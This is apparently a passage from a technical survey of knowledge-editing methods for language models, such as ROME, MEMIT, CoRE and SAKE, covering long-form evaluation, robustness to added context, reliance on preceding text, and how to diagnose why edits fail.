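Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, that good scores on short answers don't guarantee good long texts. They asked edited models for two articles per edit. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they requested one article about the tower, covering its city, country, location and architect, and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands.

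They trained a classifier to rate the articles on a scale from 1 to 7. Edit consistency measures whether an article agrees with the edit, and factual consistency whether it still agrees with other facts. The table shows the ratings of Llama-2-7b-chat's articles about the edited subjects:

| Method | Edit consistency | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 |
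| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 |

MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes. Rosati and colleagues emphasize "factual drift" after ROME and MEMIT edits, in which the articles contradict more facts that the edit was not supposed to change. In this model, fine-tuning had almost the same effect on factual consistency. The edits also had less effect on articles about related subjects, where ROME raised edit consistency only from 2.0 to 3.5.

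Some drift may be correct. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its country should change too, and a list of the original facts would count this as an error. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found changes that no edit required:

- An edit that made Paul Guimard's birthplace Russian turned him into a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. The related article still described the original person.
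- One article attributed the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple.
- An article about Milan, which an edit had moved to Japan, drifted into a description of Tokyo.
- In some articles the subject's name changed along the way, from "Delon" to "Deloy" to "Deloyg".

These examples come from the lowest-rated articles, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Scores on short answers hardly predicted the quality of the articles. They correlated only weakly with edit consistency (0.10–0.17) and hardly at all with factual and internal consistency (−0.08 to 0.05). Noise in the ratings may have weakened the correlations. Even human raters agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.348, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human survey also covered only 12 edits.

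### A sentence before the prompt

An article differs from a template in many ways. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested a smaller change by keeping the template and adding one sentence before it. Their benchmark, CHED, covers 21,782 CounterFact edits. For each edit, they collected the words that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old object and the new object. They selected up to five words in each group, favouring those that were rare in the dataset and close in meaning to the subject or object. For each selected word, GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words that included it.

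After an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the model is given a sentence about the competitions of FIBA, the international basketball federation, and then has to complete "Michael Jordan is a professional". The word "FIBA" is linked to the old object, basketball. Other sentences contain the subject, Michael Jordan, or one of the objects, basketball or soccer.

An edit counts as successful only if the next 50 tokens include the new object and not the old one. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method.

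| The added sentence contains | No edit | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no added sentence) | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| The subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| The old object | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| The new object | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| A word linked to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| A word linked to the old object | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| A word linked to the new object | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

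Park and colleagues report that edit success in Llama 3 fell by 38.2% when the sentence contained the old object. This matches the average relative loss across the seven methods they tested, including two versions of CoRE. MEMIT alone lost 49%. Two methods lost much less, but one of them, EMMET, had reduced the model's average score on general tasks from 49.9 to 7.4, so its smaller loss does not show that its edits were better.

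CoRE changes how MEMIT calculates the new value vector. MEMIT, like ROME, averages over short texts that have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses 15 sentences that contain the subject, the old object or the new object. It also adds a penalty for differences between the model's states after these sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

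Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ after sentence $i$, $L$ is the number of layers in the sum, $D$ is the length of the vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages edits that work only after particular sentences. In tests with words linked to the old object, the new sentences raised success from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. When the sentence contained the old object itself, CoRE still failed almost half the time.

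The 50-token criterion makes some of these failures hard to interpret. After an edit to the language of Colombia, one model continued "In Colombia, they understand" with "English", followed by a recommendation to learn some basic Spanish. The criterion counts this as a failure, although the edit determined the first answer.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens. MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after words linked to the old object, compared with 72.7% when they checked 50 tokens. If the edits were otherwise comparable, the old object first appeared after the tenth token in about half of the 50-token failures.

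### Facts that need the text before them

CHED adds a sentence that the model did not see during the edit. The opposite problem arises when a model learns facts from a passage and must then recall them without it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages that each state several facts, then asked about each fact separately. They used ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that train small added matrices, not ROME.

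The models recalled facts much less accurately when they came later in a passage. One measure of similarity to the right answer was up to 38.3% lower for these facts than for facts at the beginning, and another was up to 56.0% lower. When Zhou and colleagues put the original preceding text before the question, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. They made sure this text didn't contain the answer, so the models could not copy it.

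They explain the effect with a simplified transformer, in which the new answer depends on one relevant token $p$ and one incidental context token $q$. A reduced version of the argument treats $p$ and $q$ as perpendicular vectors of length 1. During training, attention gives the output layer their average, $h = (p+q)/2$. Suppose that the old answer's output vector is $ap$ and that one training step adds $\eta h$ to the new answer's output vector, which was zero. The scores are then:

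| | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| With $q$: state $(p+q)/2$ | $a/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| Without $q$: state $p$ | $a$ | $\eta/2$ |

If $\eta$ lies between $a$ and $2a$, the model has learned the new association, but the new answer outscores the old one only with the context, not when $p$ appears alone. This version leaves out any drop in the old answer's score during training, which would make the new answer more robust.

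Splitting the passages into sentences helped slightly with later facts but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because words like "he" no longer had anything to refer to. Paraphrasing the passages did not help. Varied wording did improve recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but shuffling the sentences helped at least as much. Paraphrases that keep the facts in the same order may leave the model dependent on earlier facts to recall later ones.

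Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, trains the model to make similar predictions from the whole preceding text and from only its last few tokens. It reduced the dependence on context by 45.2%. It improved editing success by 23.6% according to the abstract, but by 25.6% according to the main text.

### The same fact from the other end

A sentence can also state an edited fact without giving the model any reason to use the edited association. Suppose that ROME has moved the Space Needle to Paris. By ROME's formula, the share of the edit that a key $k$ retrieves is

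$$s(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

This equals 1 for the key of the Space Needle.

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at "Needle" is close to $k_*$, so the model receives almost the entire edit and answers "Paris". In "The best-known tower in Seattle is the", the word "Needle" doesn't occur before the model has to answer. If the key at "Seattle" has an $s$ of 0.02 (an invented value), the output there changes by only 2% of the edit, so the formula predicts that the model will still answer "Space Needle". Asked for a tower in Paris, it should still name the Eiffel Tower. Changing the fact both from tower to city and from city to tower therefore requires separate edits, as Meng and colleagues noted.

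A long answer can use the same fact in both directions. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still recommend the tower because the user asked about Seattle. Once it has written "Needle", the edit takes effect, and the next sentence may say the tower is in Paris.

Edits also often fail when a prompt describes the subject instead of naming it, or asks about the fact indirectly. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, tested ROME with other names for the subject, such as "the head of state in the US" for the president. It succeeded on 52% of these prompts in GPT-2 XL and 48% in Llama 2 7B. On two kinds of question that combine two relations, such as one about the president's son, it scored 39% and 17% in GPT-2 XL and 28% and 8% in Llama 2.

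An edit to what the model retrieves at "Needle" would not change what it retrieves at "Seattle", even if layer 18 were the only place where the model stored the tower's location. The failure in the reverse direction therefore doesn't show that ROME edited the wrong layer.

### From a failed edit to its cause

At least five causes can make an edit fail in free text, and each calls for a different experiment:

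| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The scoring | Score the same output in several ways |
| A competing word in the text | Replace it with an unrelated word |
| A key that doesn't match the edit | Insert the edited value at the subject and see whether the new answer returns |
| A second path to the old answer | Switch off the components that carry the old object |
| The wrong layer | Repeat the edit at other layers, using the best available method at each |

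Yang and colleagues' comparisons show that scoring explains much of the fall in QAEdit. Scoring can't explain all the losses in CHED, because MEMIT scores 90.9% under the same strict criterion when no sentence is added.

Competing words account for much of the rest. In the ten-token test, edits succeeded 86.5% of the time after words linked to the old object, 88.2% when Park and colleagues replaced those words with random ones, and 92.4% after unrelated sentences. The particular words mattered more when the sentence came from the user in a conversation, where edits succeeded 73.9% of the time with the linked words and 85.2% with random ones.

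Such words also distract unedited models, as in context hijacking. In CHED, adding a sentence that mentions the new, false object raised the share of unedited Llama 3 answers that would count as successful edits from 1.3% to 40.1%. This 38.8-point rise is close to the 44.5 points that MEMIT lost after a sentence with the old object. The comparison is rough, because the unedited model may not have known all the facts and an edited answer fails if it mentions both objects. Still, an edit's failure next to a competing word is weak evidence that the edit was made in the wrong place, because competing words also disrupt recall of unedited facts.

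There is less direct evidence about mismatched keys. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) shows how the representation of "Slovenia" changes with the text. Long irrelevant text moved it slightly, shuffling the words moved it substantially, and rephrasing the subject sometimes moved it far. A key with almost no similarity to the edited one can't retrieve the new value. These shifts fit the high success of edits after unrelated sentences and their lower success with other names for the subject. However, the evidence covers only one subject, and inserting the edited value in the failing texts would be a more direct test.

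*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) supports the idea of a second path. In Llama 3 models edited with ROME and MEMIT, some attention heads in later layers still carried information about the original fact to the last position. Switching these heads off partly prevented the models from returning to the old answer, so the edits had left some route to the old object intact. However, the heads may only carry information that other components supply, and because switching them off was only partly effective, there may be other causes too.

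Experiments that vary the token position of an edit are more informative than those that vary its layer. In *Everything is Editable* (2024), moving the edit from the subject's last token to the question's last token lowered ROME's success from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. This supports editing at the subject's last token. The drop may also reflect key matching, because the key at the end of a question depends more on the question's wording.

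Yang, Rosati, Park and their colleagues compared editing methods rather than the same edit at different layers, so their results don't establish whether editing a better layer would have prevented the failures. Many of the edits also had no stored fact to replace. Rosati and colleagues found that only 8% of the CounterFact edits in GPT-J and 18% in Llama-2-7b-chat changed a fact the model could already recall. A test of where to edit should use only facts the model can already recall, as Hase and colleagues did.

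It would also need to separate the effect of the layer from the quality of the edit. SAKE leaves the weights unchanged and edits the state at the last position after the final layer, where nobody claims that the model stores facts. Scialanga and colleagues fitted each edit to about 100 paraphrases of the fact and applied it only to prompts that resembled them. When they tested two prompts that cast doubt on the new answer, SAKE still produced it 92–99% of the time, compared with 14–33% for ROME in GPT-2 XL and 1–23% in Llama 2. An edit can therefore hold up against a prompt that casts doubt on it without changing the place where the model stores the fact.
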